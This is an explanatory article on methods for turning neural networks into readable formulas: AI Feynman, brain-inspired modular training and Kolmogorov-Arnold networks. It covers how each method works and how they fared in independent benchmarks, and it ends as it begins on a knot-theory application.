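# Turning trained neural networks into symbolic formulas: AI Feynman, brain-inspired modular training and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

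## AI Feynman: finding a formula in a table of numbers

Symbolic regression is the search for an exact formula that fits a table of numbers. Johannes Kepler did it by hand. He got access to the best tables of planetary positions in 1601, and after four years and about forty failed attempts he found that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. Since 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark and his group at MIT have built several methods that use neural networks for part of this work. The first, AI Feynman (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2020), is a program that finds formulas in data. Two later methods, brain-inspired modular training and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, change the network itself so that a person can read off what it computes. Tegmark ultimately hopes to turn what a network has learned into code that people can prove safe.

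### Networks, formulas and the size of the search

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. The standard kind, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), passes its inputs through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the examples. Such a network can fit almost any smooth relation, but it is large. The one in AI Feynman has six hidden layers of 128 or 64 neurons. For Newton's law of gravitation, a one-line formula with nine inputs (counting the constant G), that comes to about 50,000 weights.

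A formula is useful because people can check it. In the formula for relativistic mass, $m = m_0/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, a reader can see that the units balance, that the mass is $m_0$ at $v=0$, and that it grows without limit as $v$ approaches $c$, including at speeds nobody has measured. A network trained on the same numbers might give nearly the same outputs inside the range of the data, but nobody could tell at a glance from its weights what it does outside that range. A readable formula can still be wrong, and Udrescu, Tan and colleagues (2020) warn in *AI Feynman 2.0*, the paper on the program's second version, that people may trust a formula too much when they apply it in an untested domain.

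The hard part is finding the formula. If a program writes formulas as strings drawn from $s$ symbols, there are $s^n$ possible strings of length $n$. With 15 symbols, that makes about 760,000 strings of length five, 580 billion of length ten and $3\times10^{23}$ of length twenty. A program can skip most of them because they are meaningless, but the number still grows exponentially, and trying every string in order may take longer than the age of the universe to reach the right one.

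Before AI Feynman, researchers usually tackled this problem with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate formulas and mutates and recombines the ones that fit best. Udrescu and Tegmark regarded Eureqa, a commercial program of this kind, as by far the best competitor. But they saw that a formula can fit well and still have the wrong form, in which case small mutations are unlikely to lead to the correct one. If the true formula is a ratio, its numerator alone may fit the data terribly, so the algorithm is likely to discard it.

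### How the program works

AI Feynman relies on properties that are common in physics formulas. Their variables have units. The formulas combine a few elementary functions, tend to be smooth, and often contain polynomials of low degree. Many have symmetries, and many are separable, meaning that the function splits into a sum or product of parts that share no variables. The program tries to exploit each property in turn, and whenever one yields a smaller problem, it repeats the whole procedure on that problem.

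The program starts with dimensional analysis. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so the program writes each variable's units as a list of integer powers (of the metre, second, kilogram, kelvin and volt) and solves linear equations to find products of variables in which all units cancel. These dimensionless products become the new variables, and there are usually fewer of them than of the original variables. For an equation as simple as $E=\hbar\omega$, only a constant remains after this step.

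Next the program fits polynomials of degree zero to four, which only takes solving another set of linear equations. If that fails, it turns to brute force. It tries every valid string of length one, then every valid string of length two, and so on, with three different sets of symbols. The strings put each operator after its arguments, which makes parentheses unnecessary; the formula for relativistic momentum, $mv/\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$, takes 14 symbols. Among the formulas that fit closely enough, the program prefers short ones. It also repeats both searches on transformed data, for instance on the square or the logarithm of the output. The distance between two points is a square root, but its square is a polynomial. (The brute-force solver had a second career in MIPS, the group's 2024 method for converting small networks into Python code.)

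If these steps fail, the program trains a neural network on the table so that it can estimate $f$ at points the table doesn't contain. It uses these estimates to look for ways to simplify the problem. For example, if $f$ depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$ only through their difference, adding the same amount $a$ to both should leave $f$ unchanged. Testing this requires pairs of points that differ in exactly that way, which a table of random measurements almost never contains, so the program uses the network's values instead. If the values for $f(x_1+a, x_2+a)$ and $f(x_1,x_2)$ agree to within seven times the network's error on held-out data, the program replaces the two variables by their difference. Similar tests look for pairs that enter only as a sum, a product or a ratio.

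The test for multiplicative separability picks two constants, $c_1$ and $c_2$ (the program uses the average values of $x_1$ and $x_2$). It then gets three values from the network: $A=f(x_1,c_2)$, with the second variable held fixed, $B=f(c_1,x_2)$, with the first held fixed instead, and $C=f(c_1,c_2)$, with both fixed. The program compares

$$f(x_1,x_2)\quad\text{with}\quad\frac{AB}{C}.$$

If $f(x_1,x_2)=g(x_1)h(x_2)$, the numerator of the fraction is $g(x_1)h(c_2)\,g(c_1)h(x_2)$, which is $f(x_1,x_2)$ times $g(c_1)h(c_2)$. The denominator is also $g(c_1)h(c_2)$, so the fraction equals $f(x_1,x_2)$. For example, if $f=x_1^2(x_2+1)$, $c_1=2$ and $c_2=3$, the numerator is $4x_1^2\cdot4(x_2+1)$ and the denominator is 16, so the fraction is $x_1^2(x_2+1)$. The two differ for $f=x_1+x_2$, which is not a product. With the same constants, at $x_1=x_2=1$, the fraction is $4\cdot3/5=2.4$, while the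 function is 2. The program accepts the function as separable if the typical mismatch over the whole table, relative to the size of $f$, is less than ten times the network's error. It tests for sums in the same way, with addition and subtraction in place of multiplication and division.

Newton's law of gravitation shows the steps working together:

$$F=\frac{Gm_1m_2}{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2+\Delta z^2}.$$

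Here $\Delta x=x_2-x_1$ is the gap between the two bodies along the $x$ axis, and $\Delta y$ and $\Delta z$ are the gaps along the other two axes. The table doesn't contain the gaps. It has a column for the force and nine for the variables: $G$, the two masses and three coordinates for each body. Dimensional analysis divides the force by $Gm_1^2/x_1^2$ and leaves six ratios: $a=m_2/m_1$, $b=x_2/x_1$, and the four remaining coordinates over $x_1$, which we can call $c$, $d$, $e$ and $f$. In these variables the law reads

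$$\mathcal F=\frac{a}{(b-1)^2+(c-d)^2+(e-f)^2},$$

though of course the program doesn't know that yet. It trains a network and finds two translation symmetries, so $c-d$ becomes one variable and $e-f$ another. Four variables remain. The separability test then splits off $a$ from the rest. A polynomial fit solves the first factor at once, and it solves the second after the program turns that factor upside down. The whole run took about 100 minutes.

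The final formula describes the original data, not the network. Once the program has solved one factor, it divides the original data by that factor to get a cleaner table for the other, which also removes the network's small errors. *OccamNet* (2020), a paper on a rival method, likewise describes the network as an interpolating function for the true data. You could run AI Feynman on a table of some other trained network's inputs and outputs, and Udrescu and colleagues do suggest that symbolic regression might replace some opaque networks with formulas. The resulting formula would describe what that network outputs, but not how its weights produce it.

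### The first tests

To test AI Feynman, Udrescu and Tegmark built a dataset of 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, each with one to nine variables and no derivatives or integrals. For most equations, they drew every input uniformly between 1 and 5. They counted an equation as solved only if the program returned a formula whose difference from the true one simplified algebraically to zero, so a close fit counted as a failure.

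Given two hours of computing time per equation, AI Feynman solved all 100 and Eureqa solved 71. The paper describes the 100 equations as effectively a training set, because the program was tuned on them. A fairer test is a set of 20 harder equations from other textbooks, chosen and run only after the settings were fixed. AI Feynman solved 90% of these and Eureqa solved 15%.

AI Feynman solved most of the original 100 equations without the neural network, using dimensional analysis followed by brute force. The network mattered far more when Udrescu and Tegmark switched dimensional analysis off. The program still solved 93 of the 100, but it relied heavily on the symmetry and separability tests and used the network six times for the gravitation equation alone.

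AI Feynman failed on two formulas in the harder set because it could not split them into simpler parts. One gives the power that two orbiting masses radiate as gravitational waves. After dimensional analysis, this power is proportional to $a^2(1+a)/b^5$, which is clearly separable into a function of $a$ times a function of $b$. But the fifth power makes the values range so widely that the neural network fitted them too poorly to pass the separability test. A brute-force search for the unsplit formula would have taken about two years. For the other formula, from electrostatics, it would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe. Udrescu and Tegmark thought modest improvements would fix both failures.

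On a separate list of formulas, mostly arbitrary compositions of elementary functions with no basis in physics, AI Feynman's score fell to 66.7%, while Eureqa scored 48.9%. One would expect this drop because AI Feynman relies on physical structure.

The program needs more data when it has to use the neural network. Ten rows are enough for most of the 100 equations, but those that require the network take between a hundred and a million, with only gravitation needing a million. The program also tolerates less noise on equations that require the network. Udrescu and Tegmark added random errors to the output column and increased them until the program failed. It still found almost half of the equations with errors of 1% of the output's typical size, and most with errors of 0.01%. It found gravitation only with errors of 0.001% or less, which are far smaller than those in most real measurements.

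### What AI Feynman 2.0 changed

The second version, also from 2020, goes after both weaknesses: the short list of structures the network could detect, and the sensitivity to noise.

The first version could detect when two variables enter only through their sum, difference, product or ratio, but it had no direct test for a combination like $x^2+y^2$. The new version uses the network's gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input. Suppose $f(x,y,z)$ depends on $x$ and $y$ only through some combination $h(x,y)$. Then the $x$ and $y$ part of the gradient points in the direction in which $h$ increases fastest, or in exactly the opposite direction, whatever $z$ is. For $z/(x^2+y^2)$, the two rates are in the ratio $x:y$ at every value of $z$. For $x+yz$, they are in the ratio $1:z$, so the direction changes with $z$ and no such $h$ exists. The test doesn't require knowing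 $h$, so the program searches for $h$ only after the test shows that one exists.

To handle noise, the second version of AI Feynman replaced the first version's fixed error thresholds for accepting or rejecting formulas with a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is both simpler and more accurate. Simplicity and accuracy are both measured in bits. For data on kinetic energy, mass and speed, the frontier holds four formulas, including the classical $mv^2/2$ and Einstein's more accurate but more complicated expression. The penalty for an error grows only logarithmically with its size, so a few outliers can't pull the fit towards them. The brute-force search is also faster, because the program tests each candidate one data point at a time and drops it as soon as its average error is clearly worse than the best so far.

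Udrescu and colleagues report that the new version solved 73 of the 100 Feynman equations with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and that it typically tolerated 10 to 1,000 times as much noise as the old one. They also wrote twelve new test equations with various kinds of structure, of which the old version solved five and the new one solved all twelve. The new version solved four of the 17 problems that the old one had failed to solve. It still cannot find a long formula in a single variable, because there is nothing to split and only brute force is left. The paper also adds a way to find formulas for probability distributions from random samples alone. This method first trains a network to estimate the distribution, and it worked for eight of ten test cases.

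### How it did in other people's hands

The best independent test is SRBench, a public benchmark for symbolic regression. In *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance*, La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues (2021) used it to compare AI Feynman 2.0 with 13 other methods. They thought Eureqa was a poor baseline because it is closed software, which makes it impossible to equalize computing effort across methods, and because they concluded from their reading of the literature that several open methods would beat it.

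On clean data from problems with a known true formula, nearly all of them from the Feynman dataset, AI Feynman found the exact solution 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the next-best method. At noise levels above 0.01, four other methods did better, including a reconstruction of Eureqa's published algorithms. On 122 further datasets with no known formula, AI Feynman ranked last in accuracy among 21 methods, behind linear regression. La Cava and colleagues suspect that few of these datasets have the symmetries it looks for, and they suggest the method "may be brittle" on real or noisy data.

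The success rate was 53% here, rather than the 100% Udrescu and Tegmark had reported, because the conditions were harsher. La Cava and colleagues left out dimensional analysis, allowed one processor core for eight hours and capped the training data at 10,000 rows, when gravitation had needed a million. However, their success rule was looser, because it accepted a formula that was off by a constant term or a constant factor. The gap on noise is harder to explain. SRBench scales the noise to the size of the output, whereas the 2.0 paper describes noise of a fixed size, which would be a gentler test for any equation with large outputs. SRBench also requires one final formula from each run, while AI Feynman 2.0 produces a frontier of them. Both differences probably contribute, but nobody seems to have measured their effects separately. The SRBench figures are the safer guide for a user who has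 noisy data and no way to recognise the right answer on sight.

*Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* (2022) criticizes the dataset for drawing its values from small ranges, and *Fast Symbolic Regression Benchmarking* (2025) calls the ranges "not realistic". The speed of light, for example, takes a value between 1 and 5, which is convenient for computation but unlike laboratory data. Researchers still use the equations. *SRCO* (2026) tests a new method on them, and the developers of KANs have used them too.

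Real measurements are much harder for all methods. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) updated SRBench with 25 methods, no longer including AI Feynman, and a dozen small datasets from science, many of them historical measurements, including Kepler's and Hubble's. Only one of the 25 methods recovered any of the known physical laws, and the only law it recovered was the relation between the brightness of certain pulsating stars and their period.

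AI Feynman has had some success on astronomical data with a lot of human help. Shah, Khoo and colleagues (2025) gave it a year of hourly positions of the Moon from NASA in *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman*. The Equation of the Centre is how far the Moon runs ahead of or behind a body moving steadily in a circle. Its leading term is roughly $2e\sin M$, where $e$ measures how stretched the orbit is and $M$ is the angle the steady body would have covered. The researchers first projected the positions onto the plane of the orbit, cut them into monthly cycles and used Kepler's laws to compute the quantity the formula had to match.

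The program failed when given $M$ as input, and limiting it to trigonometric functions did not help. When given $\sin M$, $\sin 2M$ and $\sin 3M$ as inputs, it returned $0.1095\sin M$, which implies $e\approx0.0548$, close to the accepted value of 0.0549. It did not find the smaller terms of the series. By the paper's own measure of error, two of the wrong formulas from the first attempt, such as $M/(M^2+2)-0.22$, fitted the data better than the right one, so a researcher who didn't already know the answer could easily have picked one of those.

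## Brain-inspired modular training and KANs: networks trained to show their structure

AI Feynman doesn't examine the weights of its neural network, so it doesn't matter how tangled they are. They do matter in mechanistic interpretability, which means working out what a network computes from its internal parts. Most researchers in the field try to reverse engineer networks trained in the usual way, but one can also change the training or the network so that there is less to reverse engineer. In *KAN*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this "active" interpretability research and the usual kind "passive".

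Tegmark's group has tried the active approach in two ways. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) keeps the standard network and penalizes long connections. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) replace the standard network with one whose parts a person can plot.

### Brain-inspired modular training

In an MLP, you can shuffle the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, and nothing changes: the outputs are the same and so are the usual penalties on large weights. Training therefore has no reason to put related neurons side by side. In a brain, long connections cost energy and space. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, add a similar cost to artificial networks. They give each neuron a position on a plane and train the network to minimize

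$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w|,$$

where $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error, $d$ is the length of a connection, $w$ is its weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. (A similar term penalizes the constants that neurons add to their inputs.) If all connections had the same length, this would be the standard L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero wherever they are.

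Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, and it can get stuck with a useful neuron far from the neurons it connects to. To move that neuron, gradient descent would have to build a copy in a better place, which raises the penalty before lowering it. So every 200 steps the program tries swapping important neurons with others in the same layer, connections included. A swap doesn't change the network's outputs, and the program keeps it if it shortens the wiring.

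Liu and colleagues tried this on three sets of formulas. In the first, the two outputs, $x_2^2+\sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1+x_3)^3$, share no inputs, and the network split into two separate halves. In the second, the outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$, and one layer had only three active neurons, one for each square. In the third, the output was $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2+(x_3-x_4)^2}$, and a late layer kept a single active neuron that closely tracked the quantity under the root.

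A person can read the structure of a formula from such a network, but not the formula itself. The first network computes $x^2$ as roughly $-1.33x+1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$, where $\sigma(x)=x/(1+e^{-x})$ is the fixed function at each neuron. This approximates $x^2$ fairly well between −1 and 1, where the training data lay, but at $x=3$ it gives about 4.4 instead of 9.

On addition modulo 59, in which 58 + 3 = 2, BIMT produced a network with three separate modules. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module probably supplies part of the evidence, and only the total picks out the right answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but if three reliable voters lost one, the other two would still give the right answer. Adding noise of size $10^{-6}$ to the initial weights noticeably changed the wiring, although it was still tree-shaped.

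The paper reports "no or modest performance drop", which is fair for classification, where accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The description fits the formulas less well. The loss rose about eightfold on the shared squares and about elevenfold on the square root, from 0.00012 to 0.0013. Since these are mean squared errors, the typical error on the square root roughly tripled, from 0.011 to 0.036, for outputs of up to 2.8. This would hardly be visible on a plot, but it takes the network further from an exact formula.

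An independent evaluation suggests that much of the benefit comes from sparsity alone. In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) trained digit classifiers in five ways and ran an automated search for the neurons that detect circles, such as the circles that distinguish an 8 from a 3. The search copies neuron values from a run on an 8 into a run on a 3 and keeps the neurons that bring the output closest to that for the 8. The circuit from the BIMT network differed from the full network's output by 1.27 on average, compared with 2.34 for a plain L1 penalty and 8.94 for no penalty. For straight lines, however, BIMT and plain L1 were nearly equal (1.33 and 1.38). The search ran at most about 2% faster on the BIMT network than on the L1 network, and BIMT's neuron swapping raised the memory needed for training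 by almost half. Nainani tested only one small network type on one dataset, and warns that compressing a network this much may leave neurons that each respond to several unrelated things.

### The theorem behind KANs

BIMT leaves the fixed function at each neuron in place, which is why its networks have to patch a square together from copies of $\sigma$. KANs make the functions themselves learnable. The idea comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s: on a bounded domain, one can build any continuous function of several variables from continuous functions of one variable and addition. Multiplication of positive numbers is a familiar case, since $xy=\exp(\log x+\log y)$. In general, for $n$ inputs between 0 and 1,

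$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{k=1}^{2n+1}g_k\big(h_{k,1}(x_1)+\cdots+h_{k,n}(x_n)\big).$$

With two inputs, you apply an inner function $h$ to each input, add the two results and apply an outer function $g$ to the sum. You do this five times, with different functions each time, and add up the five results. That takes ten inner functions and five outer ones, each of a single variable.

The theorem would be useful for machine learning if its one-variable functions were smooth, because smooth curves of one variable are easy to learn. But it guarantees only that the functions are continuous, and the inner ones can be so jagged, even fractal, that training may never find them. Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called the theorem "irrelevant" in the title of a 1989 paper on neural networks, and this became the common view.

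Liu and colleagues accept that the inner functions can be this bad. Their answer is to use more layers than the theorem does, and to bet that most functions in science are smooth and built up from simple steps, so that smooth curves will usually be enough. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *KAN*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, illustrate the point with

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{A+B}{2}\right),\quad\text{where } A=\sin(\pi(x_1^2+x_2^2))\ \text{ and }\ B=\sin(\pi(x_3^2+x_4^2)).$$

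A network with the theorem's two layers and nine middle nodes learned wildly oscillating curves on some connections. A three-layer network, whose depth matches the formula's nesting, learned smooth curves and reached a lower error.

The theorem guarantees nothing useful for deeper networks, because it covers only the two-layer form and Liu and colleagues know of no deeper version. They prove that if a function has a representation with smooth curves, a KAN can approximate it with an error that shrinks at the same rate however many inputs there are. But in the 2025 version of their paper, they acknowledge that this assumption is "a strong one". AI Feynman relies on a similar assumption, that formulas in physics are smooth and separable.

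### What a KAN is made of

A KAN has a learnable function on every connection, and its nodes only add. If the nodes in one layer have values $x_i$, and $\phi_{j,i}$ is the function on the connection from node $i$ to node $j$ in the next layer, then node $j$ has the value

$$x'_j=\sum_i\phi_{j,i}(x_i).$$

In an MLP, the corresponding value is $\sigma\!\left(\sum_i w_{ji}x_i+b_j\right)$, where the only nonlinear step is $\sigma$, applied at the node. Liu and colleagues describe a KAN's shape by the number of nodes in each layer. A [2,5,1] KAN has two inputs, five middle nodes and one output, and therefore 2×5 + 5×1 = 15 curves. This is the shape the theorem prescribes for two inputs.

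Each curve has the form

$$\phi(x)=w_b\,\sigma(x)+w_s\,\text{spline}(x),$$

where $\sigma$ is usually the same function as in the BIMT networks. A spline is a smooth curve joined from polynomial pieces, in this case usually cubics. The program divides the range of inputs into $G$ intervals and writes the spline as a weighted sum of $G+3$ overlapping bumps, each of which covers only a few neighbouring intervals. Training adjusts the weights of the bumps, so it can reshape one stretch of the spline without disturbing the rest. For more detail, the user can switch to a finer grid in the middle of training. The program then fits the new spline to the old one and carries on from there. It also moves the grid when the values reaching a curve drift outside its range.

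A KAN can't compute anything that an MLP can't, since, according to the 2025 version, one can rewrite either as the other. The practical difference is that a person can plot every curve in a small KAN and may recognize some of them.

### From a trained KAN to a formula

The KAN paper's main demonstration uses the function

$$f(x,y)=\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2).$$

A [2,1,1] KAN can represent $\exp(\sin(\pi x) + y^2)$ exactly, with one curve for $\sin(\pi x)$, one for $y^2$ and one for the exponential. The problem is to find these curves from a table of the function's values.

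The user starts by choosing a shape that is larger than necessary, here [2,5,1]. The user also chooses the number of grid intervals and the strength $\lambda$ of a penalty that favours few active curves. The program then trains the network to minimize

$$\ell=\ell_{\text{pred}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{layers}}\left(|\Phi|_1+S(\Phi)\right).$$

The size of a curve is its average absolute output over the data, and $|\Phi|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of all the curves in a layer. The second term, $S=-\sum p\log p$, is an entropy, where $p$ is each curve's share of that sum. If all ten curves in the first layer are equally large, $S$ is $\log 10\approx2.3$. If two are equally large and the other eight are zero, $S$ falls to $\log 2\approx0.7$. Liu and colleagues found this term necessary because the network kept many duplicate curves without it.

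After training, four of the five middle nodes have almost no effect on the output. The program prunes them by keeping only nodes with at least one incoming and one outgoing curve larger than 0.01, a default that the user can change. This leaves a [2,1,1] KAN with three curves.

Next the user looks at the plot and names the curves. The paper puts it as "assuming that the user can correctly guess these symbolic formulas". Someone who has no idea can ask the program for suggestions, or let it put its top suggestion on every curve, but the candidates come from a library that people specify. The program then replaces each curve with

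$$c\,f(ax+b)+d,$$

where $f$ is the named function. It searches over a grid of values for $a$ and $b$ and finds $c$ and $d$ by linear regression. These constants are necessary because a network can shift and stretch its internal values without changing its output. The middle node might hold $2(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)+1$, for example, as long as the last curve undoes the change.

Only these constants now remain to be trained. If the loss drops to machine precision, the user can conclude that the guesses were right; otherwise it is time to guess again. In the demonstration it does drop, and the program prints

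$$1.0\,e^{1.0y^2+1.0\sin(3.14x)}.$$

The user still has to recognize 3.14 as $\pi$.

It helps that the people running this demonstration knew the answer and that the data had no noise. With real measurements, the loss would level off at the size of the noise even for the right formula, so the final check would be much less decisive. The earlier steps can go wrong too. Liu and colleagues report that an unlucky random start can leave a larger network than necessary. If the grid is too coarse, the network tends to spread one function over several curves, which makes the network harder to read.

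"KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks" presents the user's involvement as an advantage. It describes ordinary symbolic regression as either succeeding or failing, with no intermediate results for a person to inspect. A KAN gives the user plots to look at and curves to correct by hand. It can also fit a curve that is missing from the library of symbolic functions. When a formula contained a Bessel function, a wavy function common in physics, the KAN learned its shape numerically, and a physicist might recognize it from the plot.

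### Multiplication, and what KAN 2.0 added

Since the nodes of a KAN only add, even multiplication takes some work. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on $f(x,y)=xy$, and pruning left two middle nodes. The learned curves were straight lines and parabolas, and the network was using the identity

$$2xy=(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2).$$

One node computes $x+y$, which the next curve squares. The other computes $x^2+y^2$, which the network subtracts. For $x=3$ and $y=4$, this gives $49-25=24$, twice the product. All the curves are simple, but a reader has to know or rediscover the identity $(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)=2xy$ to see that the network multiplies.

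The structure isn't unique either. The follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0* (August 2024), describes a KAN that learned multiplication through a different identity, $xy=\left((x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\right)/4$, and calls this "far from obvious".

An unfamiliar structure could sometimes be a discovery. The formula for adding velocities in relativity is $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, with speeds as fractions of the speed of light. Liu and colleagues needed five layers to build it by hand, but pruning produced a network with only two. Two layers are enough if each velocity is first converted to a quantity called rapidity, because rapidities add. Liu and colleagues suggest that a KAN could have led someone to this concept. That may be so, but the rapidity solution needs only one middle node and the pruned network had two, so the network's shape alone doesn't show that it computes rapidity.

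*KAN 2.0* addresses the multiplication problem by adding nodes that multiply. A network trained on $xy$ then uses one of these nodes, and all its curves are straight lines. The paper also introduces a better measure of each curve's importance. The original method scored a curve by its own size, even if it fed into a part of the network that had no effect on the output. The new score is calculated backwards from the output, so such curves score low. Two other tools come from the group's earlier work. One rearranges neurons with BIMT's swaps. The other tests a trained network for separability and symmetry, much as AI Feynman does, and draws the result as a tree. This second tool also works on MLPs.

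Another addition, a program called kanpiler, turns formulas into networks. It breaks a formula into its operations and builds a KAN that computes it exactly. It converted all 120 equations in the Feynman dataset. Kanpiler is meant to let scientists load a known approximate law into a KAN, add some spare nodes and train the network to find the corrections.

Starting a KAN from a known approximate formula can make the result worse. In one experiment, a KAN had to find the formula for one component of the stress in a stretched elastic material. It found the right formula when it started from random curves, but when it started from the linear law that holds for small deformations, it ended up with a wrong formula that was barely more accurate than that law. The paper suggests that the linear law may lie near a poor solution that training cannot easily leave.

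Another experiment required background knowledge to recover the formula for the kinetic energy of a fast particle, $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}-1$ in suitable units. The library search could not identify this function in a single step, so the researchers told the program that the first step was a square and let it learn the second. It then ranked $x^{1/2}$ slightly above the correct $x^{-1/2}$. To pick the right one, a person has to know that the energy grows without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light.

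Size is another obstacle. *KAN 2.0* says that a KAN may be interpretable only while it is fairly small, because the combined effect of many curves is hard to follow even if each curve is readable. To illustrate faster training, the paper uses a [4,100,100,100,1] KAN, which has 20,500 curves before pruning.

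## How accurate KANs are, and whether their formulas are right

A KAN can predict well and still give a wrong formula. Researchers have tested many times whether KANs predict better than MLPs of similar size or compute. There is less evidence on whether the formulas people read off KANs are correct, and most of it comes from problems whose answers people already knew.

### How fast the error should fall

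For functions with a smooth representation, Liu and colleagues prove that a KAN with cubic splines on $G$ intervals can reach an error of at most

$$C\,G^{-4}.$$

Doubling the number of intervals cuts this bound sixteenfold. For a network of fixed shape, the number of parameters grows in proportion to $G$, so the error should also fall as the fourth power of the number of parameters. An older theory of function fitting gives an exponent of only $4/d$ for cubic pieces, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, doubling the parameters would then reduce the error by less than 3%.

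The theorem guarantees that good curves exist, but not that training will find them, and the constant $C$ may depend on the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,1,1] KAN on $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, a function for which that shape is ideal. The error fell with an exponent of about 3, so doubling the number of grid intervals cut it roughly eightfold. A few test points, probably near the edge of the domain, had much larger errors than the rest. The median error fell with an exponent closer to 4.

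A finer grid also needs more data. For a [2,5,1] KAN with 1,000 training examples, the test error was lowest at around 50 intervals and rose on finer grids. At 67 intervals, the network's 15 curves have about as many adjustable numbers as there are examples.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues compared KANs with MLPs on five functions chosen for their smooth representations. The KANs' error fell almost as fast as the theory predicts, while the MLPs' error levelled off early. The best KAN also had a lower error than the MLP on all 15 special functions they tried, such as Bessel functions. On a differential equation, a small KAN had one-hundredth the squared error of an MLP with 100 times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues concede that this last test may be unfair to MLPs, because the true solution was a simple formula.

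On 27 equations from the Feynman dataset, KANs did no better on average than MLPs, which is surprising because KANs are meant for this kind of formula. The MLP had the lowest error on 9 equations, and one of three KAN versions (hand-built, pruned or unpruned) had the lowest error on the other 18. Liu and colleagues suspect that these equations are too simple for KANs to have much advantage.

KANs are also slow to train, usually taking about ten times as long as MLPs with the same number of parameters. This is partly because every connection has its own function, so the computer can't process them all in one batch. Liu and colleagues regard the slowness as an engineering problem, which they did not try hard to solve.

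### Comparisons at equal cost

Two networks with equal numbers of parameters can differ greatly in how much arithmetic they need. Yu, Yu and Wang (2024), in *KAN or MLP*, give formulas for both. For a cubic spline with five intervals, a KAN connection has 11 adjustable numbers and takes about 262 arithmetic operations, while an MLP connection has one adjustable number and takes two operations. They therefore ran each comparison twice, once with parameters matched and once with operations matched. Their average results were:

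| Task | Datasets | KAN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular data (accuracy) | 8 | 85.96% | 86.16% |
| Images (accuracy) | 8 | 77.88% | 85.88% |
| Text (accuracy) | 2 | 79.95% | 80.45% |
| Audio (accuracy) | 2 | 15.49% | 17.74% |
| Special functions (error) | 8 | 0.0012 | 0.0074 |

The gap is large only for images and for special functions, which Yu and colleagues took from the original KAN paper. KANs did better on seven of the eight special functions when the networks had the same number of parameters. When the networks used the same number of operations, KANs did better on two, worse on one and about the same on the other five.

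Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs spline activations, and these MLPs matched or beat the KANs on all eight functions. Most of the advantage seems to come from having learnable curves, and putting them on the connections seems to add little accuracy. Placing the curves there may still make the network easier to read, since each curve then takes in a single quantity instead of a weighted sum, but this experiment measured only accuracy.

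They also tested whether KANs forget less than MLPs. A network that learns one task and then another often loses its ability to do the first. A KAN's splines should reduce this problem, because new data changes only nearby stretches of a curve. Liu and colleagues had trained a KAN and an MLP on a curve with five peaks, one peak at a time. The KAN kept the earlier peaks and the MLP lost them, but Liu and colleagues warned that the result might not carry over to problems with many inputs.

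KANs' resistance to forgetting did not carry over to images of digits. Yu and colleagues trained networks first on the digits 0 to 2, then on 3 to 5, then on 6 to 9. By the end, the KANs' accuracy on the first two groups was 0%, while the MLPs' was still between 50% and 75%. This is probably because different digits use the same range of brightness at each pixel, so training on new digits changes the same parts of the KANs' learned curves.

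In a more recent study, *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?*, Toledo, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) compared KANs with MLPs on 12 tabular datasets. The KANs were more accurate on nine, and their average advantage was 1.8 percentage points. But they took between 50 and 2,300 times as long to train across the 12 datasets. On nine of the datasets, both networks had two hidden layers of 16 nodes, which gave the KANs about 16 times as many parameters. An MLP with 16 times as many parameters might well have closed the gap. Toledo and colleagues also tuned neither network, and only the MLPs used dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and can hurt a network this small.

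In their critical review *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Hou, Ji and colleagues (2024) conclude that KANs beat MLPs only at symbolic regression and run 1.36 to 100 times slower. They rely heavily on the comparison by Yu and colleagues, so their verdict is not independent evidence. They also write that there is no rigorous foundation for the claim that KANs beat the "curse of dimensionality", the steep rise in difficulty as inputs are added. This criticism is too strong, because Liu and colleagues do prove a theorem to support the claim, but there is usually no way to tell in advance whether a function meets the theorem's smoothness condition.

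Hou and colleagues attribute the poor results on images to sharp edges, which they say smooth curves fit badly. This explanation isn't convincing for a plain KAN, because its first curves take a pixel's brightness as input, not its position. An edge in the picture therefore need not produce a jump in any curve.

### Formulas for knots

The KAN paper's best-known application is in knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians tell knots apart by quantities that stay the same however one deforms the loop. One of these is the signature, an even whole number. Researchers at DeepMind had trained an MLP to predict the signature from 17 other quantities, then worked out which inputs mattered most. This led mathematicians to a formula and then to a new theorem.

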